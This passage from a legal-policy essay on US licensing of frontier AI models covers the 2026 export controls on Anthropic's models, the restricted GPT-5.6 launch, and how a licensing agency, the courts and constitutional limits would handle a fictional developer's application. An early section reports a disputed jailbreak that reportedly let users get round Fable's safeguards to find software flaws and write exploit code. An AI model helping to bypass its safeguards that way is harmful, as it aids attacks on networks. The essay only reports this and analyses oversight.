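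It was also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown says a pending bill would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests the bureau lacked it.

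The government's best reply is probably that a model's abilities can be copied from its answers, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its runnable version. That is also possible with enough work, yet the export rules don't treat giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

The letter did not identify the problem with Anthropic's models. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It said it had received only verbal evidence of one, which involved asking Fable to read some software and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Mayer Brown, citing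 public reports, describes a more serious concern, that the jailbreak let people use Fable to find unknown flaws and write code to exploit them. The government has not published evidence that would show which account is correct.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, but Kessler said they did not have to approve this kind of letter. Congress has also exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the notice that agencies must normally give license holders.

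On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Three days later, Lutnick let "trusted partners" on a list use Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models.

Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" in his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not tell from either phrase how to avoid the same treatment.

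### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave access to GPT-5.6 to a small group whose participation, it wrote, "has been shared with the government". This wording leaves open whether officials chose the participants or only saw their names. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including people who defend computer networks (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

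The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company scheduled the public launch for July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted".

### The framework that the White House kept private

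On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it did not release the document. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials reviewed the framework with a group of invited companies.

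Some of the framework's contents leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies would conduct the reviews, and developers should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access. Nolan reads the limit on employees as applying to the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, but most of that use would already have happened because the review starts just before launch.

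The voluntary framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In late September, Trump and several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, and in October he created a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations and is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

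On December 3, six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have internal controls in place by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Neither commitment requires the companies to get government approval before releasing a model.

| Step | Authority claimed | Criterion | Notice to developers | Remedy | Outcome |
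|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | President's general powers | Classified cyber benchmarks | Published order, secret threshold | No enforceable rights | Led to the August framework |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use, with no technical threshold | Private letter, effective at once | License application or lawsuit | Withdrawn after 18 days |
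| GPT-5.6 request | None reported | Security concerns, with no published test | Private request before launch | OpenAI could decline | Public launch 13 days after the preview |
| August framework | Executive order | Closed-source, state-of-the-art models with national security risks | Briefings for invited companies | Developers could decline; the order gives no enforceable rights | Still unpublished in September |

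### The argument over de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though none did by itself. It says the administration was deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. Developers went along because they had seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", so the criticism does not come only from the president's usual opponents.

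The Center for American Progress worries most about favoritism. An administration that chose trusted partners in secret could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. It could also hold back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February and March it had declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued over those actions, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the government's record justifying them as "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court's finding does not prove that the export controls were retaliation, and the center concedes they may have been legitimate.

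The government says that testing is voluntary and that each company decides when to release its models, and there is some support for this. No rule required other developers to apply for anything, and a company that declined to join the framework could have released a model legally. The center also gives too much weight to the "green light" for GPT-5.6, which it treats as formalizing government approval. The report of that green light relied on an anonymous source, and the White House denied it.

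Kessler's testimony is harder to reconcile with a voluntary system. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway, S&P Global reports. He presented export controls as a possible penalty for staying out of the program.

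Under Biber and Ruhl's definition of a permit, Anthropic faced something very close to a real licensing requirement for 18 days. It needed an agency's permission for foreign access that would otherwise have been unlawful, although it is doubtful that Congress had delegated this power. OpenAI did not need permission to release GPT-5.6, but it faced pressure that the controls on Anthropic made more credible. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of that pressure, but calling it a "system" suggests more regular rules than the administration had.

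### Approval without published criteria

Anthropic could not have known in advance what would satisfy the government. It says it worked with federal officials and other testers for weeks before Fable's launch, and that nobody found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The Commerce Department acted anyway. A published standard might have allowed narrow jailbreaks and prohibited universal ones, or required developers to detect and block jailbreaks within a set time. If the unwritten standard was that a model must have no jailbreaks at all, Anthropic thinks no current model from any company would meet it.

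Outsiders also could not check whether the government treated companies equally. If GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws, as Anthropic claimed, the government needed some other reason to restrict only Anthropic's models. It may have had one, such as abilities that the demonstration did not reveal. With a published criterion and written reasons, a court or congressional committee could have compared the two cases.

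The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish which capabilities it tests, who decides and how long a review may take. Existing export law offers one way to do part of this. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could identify the technical features that concern it and then publish a control that applies to every developer's models.

Private letters are faster than regulation. The directive stopped public access within hours, while a new regulation could have taken months, and that difference mattered if the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials feared. Speed is a good argument for an emergency power, which Anthropic supports as part of a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute. It is a weaker argument for handling planned releases by letter, since the developer can notify the government well before the launch.

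The events of summer 2026 are limited evidence of how a licensing agency created by Congress would perform. Congress could require public criteria, written reasons and a hearing, though it could also let the agency classify its criteria. The administration settled two cases in under three weeks each, but senior officials were closely involved, so the cases are little evidence of how long a permanent agency would take with a queue of applicants. Both companies complied, so neither case shows how an agency would deal with a company that refused. The government did not publish its test results, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tests found real dangers or missed others.

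The administration's decisions centered on what the models could do and how well their safeguards worked. No reports indicate that it considered the developers' finances or the fitness of their executives. These decisions don't show that a license has to depend on evaluations, because officials were responding to a fear of cyberattacks and their main legal tool was a law that controls exports of particular technologies. Congress could write a law that applied to the company as a whole.

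## How an agency would decide an application

A licensing agency would need a more regular procedure than the private letters and requests of summer 2026, and Congress would set much of that procedure in the statute.

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer from earlier examples, applies for a license to develop frontier models and release its newest one. Its file contains:

- a report from an outside team that spent six weeks trying to steal Alder's model weights and failed
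- background checks on its executives, which found nothing of concern
- a $2 billion insurance policy
- a test in which the new model tried 30 times to break into a well-defended network and never succeeded
- a biology test in which two experts thought the model's answers would give an attacker little help

The evidence about the model is limited. A model that fails 30 times in a row could still have a true success rate of almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In the biology test, nobody compared people who had the model with people who didn't.

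### From filing to decision

Staff would first check that the application was complete, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does within 60 days for new drugs. Before 1962 this check was especially important because a drug application took effect automatically if the FDA did not act in time. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market largely by telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock. An AI agency could misuse the same power to put off an awkward decision. The statute could prevent this by giving staff 30 days to identify everything missing in a single list.

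The agency would then examine the evidence. Its staff might question Alder's engineers, inspect its data centers and repeat the break-in test with more attempts.

Federal law generally requires public comment when an agency writes a rule, but not when it decides one company's application. Congress would have to choose whether to require comment on license applications. The FDA keeps most of a pending drug application confidential, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announces reactor applications and lets affected people request a hearing. Researchers who had found a weakness in Alder's earlier models might comment on its application, but so might rivals who wanted to delay it.

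Finally, the agency would decide whether Alder had met the statutory standard and explain why. If the law required a formal hearing, the decision would have to give findings and reasons on every material issue, under GovInfo's *Hearings; presiding employees; powers and duties; burden of proof; evidence*. Otherwise, a brief statement of the grounds for refusal would usually be enough. "Insufficient evidence on cyber risk" might meet that requirement without telling Alder what to fix. The FDA's refusal letters are a better model because they list an application's deficiencies and, where possible, recommend how to address them.

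### One file under three standards

The Atomic Energy Act requires a nuclear plant to give the public "adequate protection", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules require "reasonable assurance" of safety. Both standards allow some risk. Congress left the commission to decide how much protection is adequate, and the commission has done so mostly through detailed technical rules.

An AI agency would start without such rules. One official could consider Alder's file as a whole and reason that, because the weights are secure, Alder could withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. That official might therefore grant the license but limit the release to vetted customers until Alder had done more tests. Another official could look at the same file and conclude that 30 attempts provide no assurance.

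Drug law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. It defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. If Congress required the same quality of evidence that a model was safe, Alder's application would fail. Alder could fix the biology test by giving the model to one group of volunteers and only a search engine to another. The break-in test would be harder to fix, because Alder has to show that a dangerous ability is absent, while a drug company has to show that an effect is present. Under this standard, the agency might approve very few frontier models until evaluation methods improved.

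"Substantial evidence" also has a much weaker meaning. A court reviewing an agency's decision often asks only whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate. The D.C. Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court in Washington, applied this test when it upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to revoke China Telecom's authority to operate in the United States. If Congress used the phrase in an AI licensing law without the drug law's definition, it might adopt the weaker test by accident.

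Broadcasters must show that a license would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". A similar standard applies to telephone carriers, and the commission used it to revoke the authorizations of two other Chinese-owned companies. The companies argued that the commission should consider only threats to the telephone network, not whether their operations could help China spy. Judge Katsas (2023) rejected that argument in *Pacific Networks Corp. and ComNet (USA) LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, finding that the standard plainly covered espionage.

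Under a public interest standard, the AI agency could consider Alder's contribution to medical research, its data centers' electricity use, or competition with China. It could find grounds in the same file to grant or refuse the license, and the test results might not decide the outcome. The FRONTIER Act's standard for outside assessors is that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is narrower, but it also involves weighing very different things against each other.

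### The burden of proof

When the evidence is thin, the decision often depends on who has to prove the case. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) argue in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* that a high-risk system should be presumed unlawful until its developer shows that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. They adapt this presumption from European data protection law, which makes organizations that process personal data responsible for demonstrating compliance.

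Malgieri and Pasquale favor requiring proof before launch partly because regulators have fewer resources than developers and know less about the systems. Banning a product after people have come to depend on it can also cause harm. When Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2023, Malgieri and Pasquale report that many users were distressed. They think the authority was right to act, but that requiring proof before launch would have avoided the dilemma.

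Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal fits systems with a defined use better than frontier models. They discuss research that found signs of Parkinson's disease in the way people moved a computer mouse. An agency could license a hospital to use this method for early diagnosis and forbid a company from using it to discriminate against people with the disease. Alder's model has thousands of uses, so the agency could not judge whether it was appropriate for each one. Malgieri and Pasquale also acknowledge that the grounds for refusing a license need more work. Until Congress or the agency supplies those grounds, Alder would bear the burden of proof without knowing what it has to prove.

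The Administrative Procedure Act's default rule for formal hearings is similar for new applications. Unless another statute provides otherwise, "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" (text from GovInfo). Alder has the burden because it is asking for an order granting a license. If the agency later seeks to revoke the license, the agency normally has the burden.

Courts generally take this to mean proving that something is more likely true than not. If Alder only had to show that its model was more likely safe than dangerous, it could get a license despite a 40 percent chance of disaster. Congress should therefore write the tolerated risk into the fact to be proved, for example by requiring proof that the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year is below 1 in 100,000. Alder would then have to persuade the agency that this was probably true. No series of 30 tests could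 do that alone, so Alder's case would also depend on how likely an attack was and how well its safeguards worked.

The table shows how the standard and the burden might combine for Alder's file.

| Standard | If Alder must prove safety | If the agency must prove danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | License with a limited release, or refusal | License |
| Substantial evidence, as in drug law | Refusal | License |
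| Public interest | Depends on the agency's priorities | Probably a license |

If the agency had the burden of proof, Alder could benefit from testing its model poorly. Putting the burden on Alder gives it a reason to test well, but a safe model might stay off the market because nobody knows how to prove it is safe.

### A missed deadline

The Administrative Procedure Act requires only that an agency decide a license application "within a reasonable time". If the new statute set no firmer deadline, Alder could ask a court to order a decision, but the court would rarely tell the agency what to decide.

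Congress could set a deadline of, say, 180 days and specify what happens if the agency misses it. It could let Alder release the model, as the American AI Security Act would if the government finished its review late. Congress moved away from this approach for drugs in 1962, when it required the FDA's approval before a new drug could be sold. Making Alder wait is safer, but a frontier model can lose much of its commercial value in six months. A compromise would allow a small release to vetted customers after the deadline if the agency had already checked Alder's security. License fees, which Malgieri and Pasquale suggest as a way to fund regulators, could pay for enough staff to make missed deadlines less common.

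If a company applies on time and in the proper form to renew a license for a continuing activity, the Act keeps the old license in force until the agency decides. This protects Alder from losing its business because of a backlog. It could also leave Alder operating for months under conditions written for weaker models, so the agency would need a way to tighten those conditions in the meantime.

### Hearings and the chance to comply

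A formal agency hearing resembles a trial, with an impartial presiding officer, evidence from both sides and cross-examination where it is needed to establish the facts. According to the National Archives, the Administrative Procedure Act requires a formal hearing when another statute calls for a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". If Congress left out that language, the agency could usually decide from written submissions. The Act loosens these rules for first-time applications. The agency may take the evidence in writing if this does not harm a party's case, and the staff who investigated the applicant may advise the officials who decide.

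The formal hearing requirement has two exemptions that could matter for AI. It does not cover decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections", or the conduct of military or foreign affairs. A license that depended only on an evaluation score might therefore come with fewer procedural protections than one that also depended on Alder's security and management. That makes sense when a test has an obvious result, such as whether a tank leaks, but less sense for AI evaluations, because experts can disagree about what a result means, as they could over METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring a hearing whenever a developer disputed the interpretation of a test.

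The Act normally gives a license holder notice and a chance to comply before its license is withdrawn, but not after willful misconduct or in urgent cases. China Telecom complained that it never got this chance. The D.C. Circuit found that the company had not effectively refuted the government's claim that national security justified faster action. In any case, the commission had repeatedly invited the company to respond and to suggest measures short of revocation. The court also thought another chance to comply would be futile, since China Telecom could not remove the concern about its Chinese ownership.

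Alder could often address a safety problem. If the agency found that a new model could break into networks, Alder might restrict access, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model. A serious lie to the agency would be harder to remedy. In the Pacific Networks case, the carriers had given the commission misleading answers about their ownership and who could access their records. Katsas accepted the commission's view that an agreement to reduce the risk could not work with companies it did not trust, because nobody could monitor them well enough to know whether they were complying.

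### Suspension under Mathews v. Eldridge

The Constitution also limits how an agency can take a license away. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the government could stop a man's disability benefits before holding a hearing. The Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake and the value of additional procedures; and the government's interest, including the cost of those procedures. These factors matter more for a company that already holds a license than for an applicant, because an applicant often has no constitutionally protected right to the license.

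Suppose Alder now has its license. In a new government test, its model breaks into a realistic network in three of ten attempts, and the agency suspends the license that afternoon.

Alder has a substantial private interest. It has earned $5 billion over the past three years, so a 45-day suspension that stopped all sales would cost it roughly $200 million at that rate, and customers might switch to a rival permanently. But a company with cash in the bank can usually survive a short interruption better than a person who depends on benefits.

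The risk of a mistake depends on what the two sides disagree about. Alder might say the testers accidentally left an administrator's password where the model could read it. Giving Alder the test logs and repeating the test without the password might settle that in two days, while a trial-like hearing would take until next month. The extra step would be very useful and take few resources, so this factor favors requiring it.

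The China Telecom case supports refusing such a step less strongly than it might seem. The D.C. Circuit thought a live hearing would add little, largely because the company had not disputed the main facts, such as who owned it and what its equipment could do. A dispute over an AI evaluation would be about the facts.

The government's interest in preventing a serious cyberattack is strong enough to justify acting before a hearing. It is a much weaker reason to refuse a hearing afterwards, because the model is already switched off. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), after New York suspended a harness racing trainer whose horse had tested positive for a drug. The state could suspend him on the basis of the test without a prior hearing, but it violated the Constitution by not ensuring a prompt hearing afterwards. On that reasoning, suspending Alder immediately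 would probably be lawful if the agency shared the logs with Alder and heard its objections within days.

The FRONTIER Act's procedure for emergency orders mostly follows this pattern. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the commerce secretary made a new finding of danger. The developer could seek an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The secretary could skip advance notice only if the danger was too immediate to allow it.

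Courts have already disagreed about what process the government owes an AI company. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to relax contractual limits on how Claude could be used. The Pentagon claimed an "urgent national security interest" in acting immediately, but its chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove the products, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) notes. The court ruled 2–1 for the government. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Anthropic's due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly explained the decision and let the company contest it.

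A month earlier, a federal judge in California had ruled on broader restrictions in the same dispute over government contracts and found that the government should have given Anthropic a fair process before acting. Anthropic has challenged the D.C. Circuit's ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A suspended license would stop Alder from selling to anyone, so Alder would have a stronger private interest than a company that had lost some of its customers.

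### Confidential and classified evidence

Alder's application would contain trade secrets and details of its defenses that could help a thief. The agency could publish its reasons and a summary of the evidence without revealing either. Malgieri and Pasquale want at least a summary of each developer's justification to be public, so that people affected by a system can challenge it. They criticize the European Union's draft AI law for keeping all such assessments confidential.

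Evidence that the agency withholds from Alder is a more serious problem because Alder cannot respond to it. In a formal hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act limits the agency to evidence in the record and, according to GovInfo, requires it to make that record available to the parties. To rely on classified tests, the agency would need an exemption or a different procedure.

The Federal Communications Commission largely avoided this difficulty with China Telecom. Its *Order on Revocation and Termination* rested on "the extensive unclassified record alone", although the government also had classified evidence. The judges read that evidence privately, looking for anything that might help the company, and found nothing. China Telecom had separately sought access to the government's surveillance material, but the court dismissed that dispute as moot, according to Justia's *USA v. China Telecom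 (Americas) Corporation* (2022). The court therefore did not decide whether the company had a right to see the material.

An AI agency would sometimes have to rely on classified evidence. If a model helped solve a problem in nuclear weapon design, the question, the answer and the reason the answer was dangerous might all be secret. A judge could read the transcript but might not know whether the testers had made a technical mistake. Congress could let a few Alder employees with security clearances examine the evidence and reply to it in a closed hearing. Alder's managers would also need an unclassified summary of which ability had caused concern and what they could do about it. Without these safeguards, an official could call almost any refusal a matter of national security and leave Alder unable to contest it.

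### Detailed rules or broad discretion

With a detailed rule, Alder would know in advance what it had to do, and it would be easier to see whether the agency treated companies equally. But the rule would go out of date. A rule that named a particular test network and required 30 failed break-in attempts could become useless once developers trained their models on similar networks or attackers found better software. Models could change again while the agency sought public comment on a replacement rule.

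Broad discretion lets an agency respond faster, but officials can use it for purposes unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. The center wants any restriction on a model to be disclosed, open to challenge in court and possibly subject to a congressional override. Disclosure and court access would help against favoritism, but an override might not, because it would bring back political votes on individual companies.

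An agency with broad discretion might not publish its criteria voluntarily. In the Pacific Networks case, the carriers objected that the commission had judged them individually instead of first writing a general rule. Katsas found that the law did not require one. Unless Congress required an AI agency to write such a rule, the agency might develop its criteria one application at a time, and Alder, if it applied first, would learn them from the decision on its own application.

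Congress could divide the work by how quickly each part is likely to change. The statute would fix the standard, the burden of proof, the deadline and the duty to give reasons. Regulations would set minimum security and reporting requirements. Published guidance would set out the tests, and the agency could update it every few months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses guidance this way, describing methods it accepts but letting applicants propose others. Alder could follow the current guidance or argue for a better test. The agency would have to explain in writing if it rejected that test or departed from its own guidance.

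## Judicial review and constitutional limits

Suppose Congress has passed a law that forbids anyone to "release" a frontier model without a license, and the licensing agency refuses an application from a developer called Alder for two reasons. First, the agency thinks Alder has already broken the law, because Alder's staff have used the model for months and the agency reads "release" to include internal use. Second, it considers 30 failed break-in attempts too few to show that the model is safe. If Alder sues, a federal court will treat these two reasons very differently.

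### The meaning of the law and the weight of the evidence

The meaning of "release" is a legal question. For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can consider the agency's view, but if they think "release" means giving the model to outsiders, the agency loses on that point, even if its reading is sensible policy.

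Congress can avoid this by authorizing the agency to define "release" in a regulation. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate this choice, and courts then check that the agency stayed within the limits of that authority and reasoned properly.

On a technical question such as whether 30 attempts are enough, the court mainly examines the agency's reasoning. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, then dropped the requirement because drivers could detach the belts. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. If Alder had offered to limit its model to vetted customers and the agency ignored that offer when it refused the license, it would have made a similar mistake.

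Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the Court decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain nuclear wastes, once permanently stored, would release nothing harmful into the environment, though it admitted this was uncertain. The Court unanimously upheld the rule, explaining that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

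The agency makes that kind of prediction when it decides how many failed attempts rule out a dangerous ability. It could explain that a model that succeeds almost 10 percent of the time might still fail 30 times in a row. Even a judge who personally found Alder's evidence convincing would probably accept that explanation and uphold the refusal.

*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) is a closer precedent because it involved companies that needed approval before selling a product. The FDA had refused applications for flavored e-cigarette liquids because the companies lacked strong evidence that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the products' appeal to young people. The companies complained that the agency had changed its evidence requirements after they applied. The Supreme Court largely sided with the FDA, finding its decisions consistent enough with its loosely worded guidance.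 An AI agency that set out its tests in guidance might get similar leeway.

Even if Alder wins, the court will normally send the application back to the agency rather than grant the license. The FDA refused the e-cigarette applications in 2021, and the Supreme Court did not rule on those refusals until 2025. A frontier model would be obsolete after a four-year delay, so even a wrong refusal could be final in practice.

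Courts would review approvals less often than refusals. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed the abortion drug mifepristone could not challenge the FDA's looser rules for it, because they could not show that the rules injured them. A researcher who thought the agency had licensed a dangerous model would face the same obstacle. An agency that wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore have more reason to approve a model it had doubts about than to refuse it.

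### How much Congress can leave to the agency

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that an old provision of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the power industry away from coal. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic unprecedented, and the order might have been open to the same objection.

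The major questions doctrine is a rule for reading statutes, so it would not stop Congress from explicitly requiring developers to hold a license. It could still limit how the agency later uses the statute. If the statute covered only the release of models, a court would probably not let the agency use it to pause all frontier training. Congress should therefore state in the statute whether the agency can control training and internal use.

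A separate rule prevents Congress from giving away its lawmaking power without guidance. The Supreme Court applied this rule leniently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), voting 6–3 to uphold a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service because Congress had set the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. A licensing law that named the dangers a license should prevent would probably survive a challenge easily. A law that let the agency decide both who needed a license and the grounds for refusing it would be more vulnerable.

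The same case supports the FRONTIER Act's use of independent verification organizations. The Court allowed a private company to administer the phone fund because the FCC makes the final decisions. The Act's private verifiers can recommend changes but cannot block a model. A law that let them veto a release on their own would be legally riskier.

The Constitution also limits how an agency can impose fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own in-house judge to fine a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud, because he had a right to a jury. An agency could probably still refuse or withdraw a license itself, since neither action is a claim for money. It would be safest to seek large fines in court, as the attorney general would under the FRONTIER Act. If Alder were accused of lying about a test, the agency could withdraw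 its license while a jury decided on the fine, and the two might disagree about whether Alder had lied.

### Presidential control of the regulators

Several proposals, including the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, call for an independent oversight body. Congress used to give such bodies some independence by forbidding the president to fire their leaders without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it.

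The Court did not fully define executive power, but it said that an agency exercises this power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An agency that licensed AI developers would do that, so the president could probably fire its leaders at will. On the same day, the Court upheld the removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

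The ruling would affect the FRONTIER Act less, because the act gives its powers to Commerce Department officials, who already answer to the president. The ruling matters more for designs that rely on a commission to prevent political favoritism.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a quorum of commissioners before the agency acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote requirement would force the majority to persuade at least one member of the minority.

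But the president could now fire both opponents. The agency would then be unable to approve any model if it needed four votes to grant a license, or to stop any if it needed four votes to refuse one and applications otherwise took effect automatically. Congress would have to decide which failure was less dangerous. Written criteria and court review would be more dependable protections, because the president cannot fire federal judges.

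### Licensing as a prior restraint on speech

A law that requires government permission before someone speaks or publishes is a prior restraint, and courts presume such laws are unconstitutional. Opponents of licensing can argue that publishing a model is speech.

The best-known free-speech challenge to a licensing rule for software comes from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but the government treated posting it online as an export that required a license. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the export rules gave officials too much discretion. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The opinion in *Bernstein*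 is therefore useful for its reasoning but doesn't bind any court.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) shows what would follow if a court accepted that reasoning. Ronald Freedman had shown a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, although the state conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and required three safeguards for film censorship:

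1. The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film.
2. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief.
3. The court must decide promptly.

Under Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film licensing board must decide promptly, go to court itself if it wants to block a film, and prove there that the film is unprotected. A conventional AI license would have none of these safeguards. The developer would have to prove its model safe, might wait six months for an answer, and would have to sue to challenge a denial. If releasing a model is like showing a film for First Amendment purposes, the usual design of a product license is unconstitutional.

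Supporters of licensing can reply that the government would be regulating what a model does, as it regulates other dangerous products. A model that breaks into a hospital's network does harm even if nobody reads its output. The *Bernstein* panel also limited its ruling to source code, which programmers can read, and did not rule on the machine-readable version. Model weights are more like machine-readable code, since people can't read an argument in billions of numbers.

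Another appeals court accepted a similar distinction in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It recognized the code of a program that unlocked DVDs as speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function.

This reply is strong for cyberattacks and weaker for biology. In a biology evaluation, experts read a model's answers and judge how much the information would help an attacker, so the result depends on what the text communicates. The Supreme Court faced a comparable problem in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where a ban on supporting terrorist groups covered training them in international law. The government argued that the law regulated conduct, but the Court treated it as a restriction on speech and upheld it on national security grounds. A license refusal based on a model's detailed help with a biological weapon might survive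 on the same grounds, while a refusal based on a vague "public interest" probably would not.

Courts have not settled whether AI output is speech. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida declined, in a preliminary ruling, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The case was a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and did not concern licensing.

The strength of a speech claim would depend largely on what the license controlled. A company that trains a model and keeps it private publishes nothing, so it would have a weak claim against a license for training. Someone who wants to publish weights for other researchers to study is in nearly the same position as Bernstein. An agency that refused to license a model because of its political answers would lose under almost any legal theory.

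### Speech problems with company licenses and model approvals

A company license based on security, containment and insurance does not require the agency to examine what any model writes. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without the *Freedman* safeguards, because officials did not consider what people planned to say. The city still needed clear standards and court review. A narrow company license would have a good chance of meeting that test.

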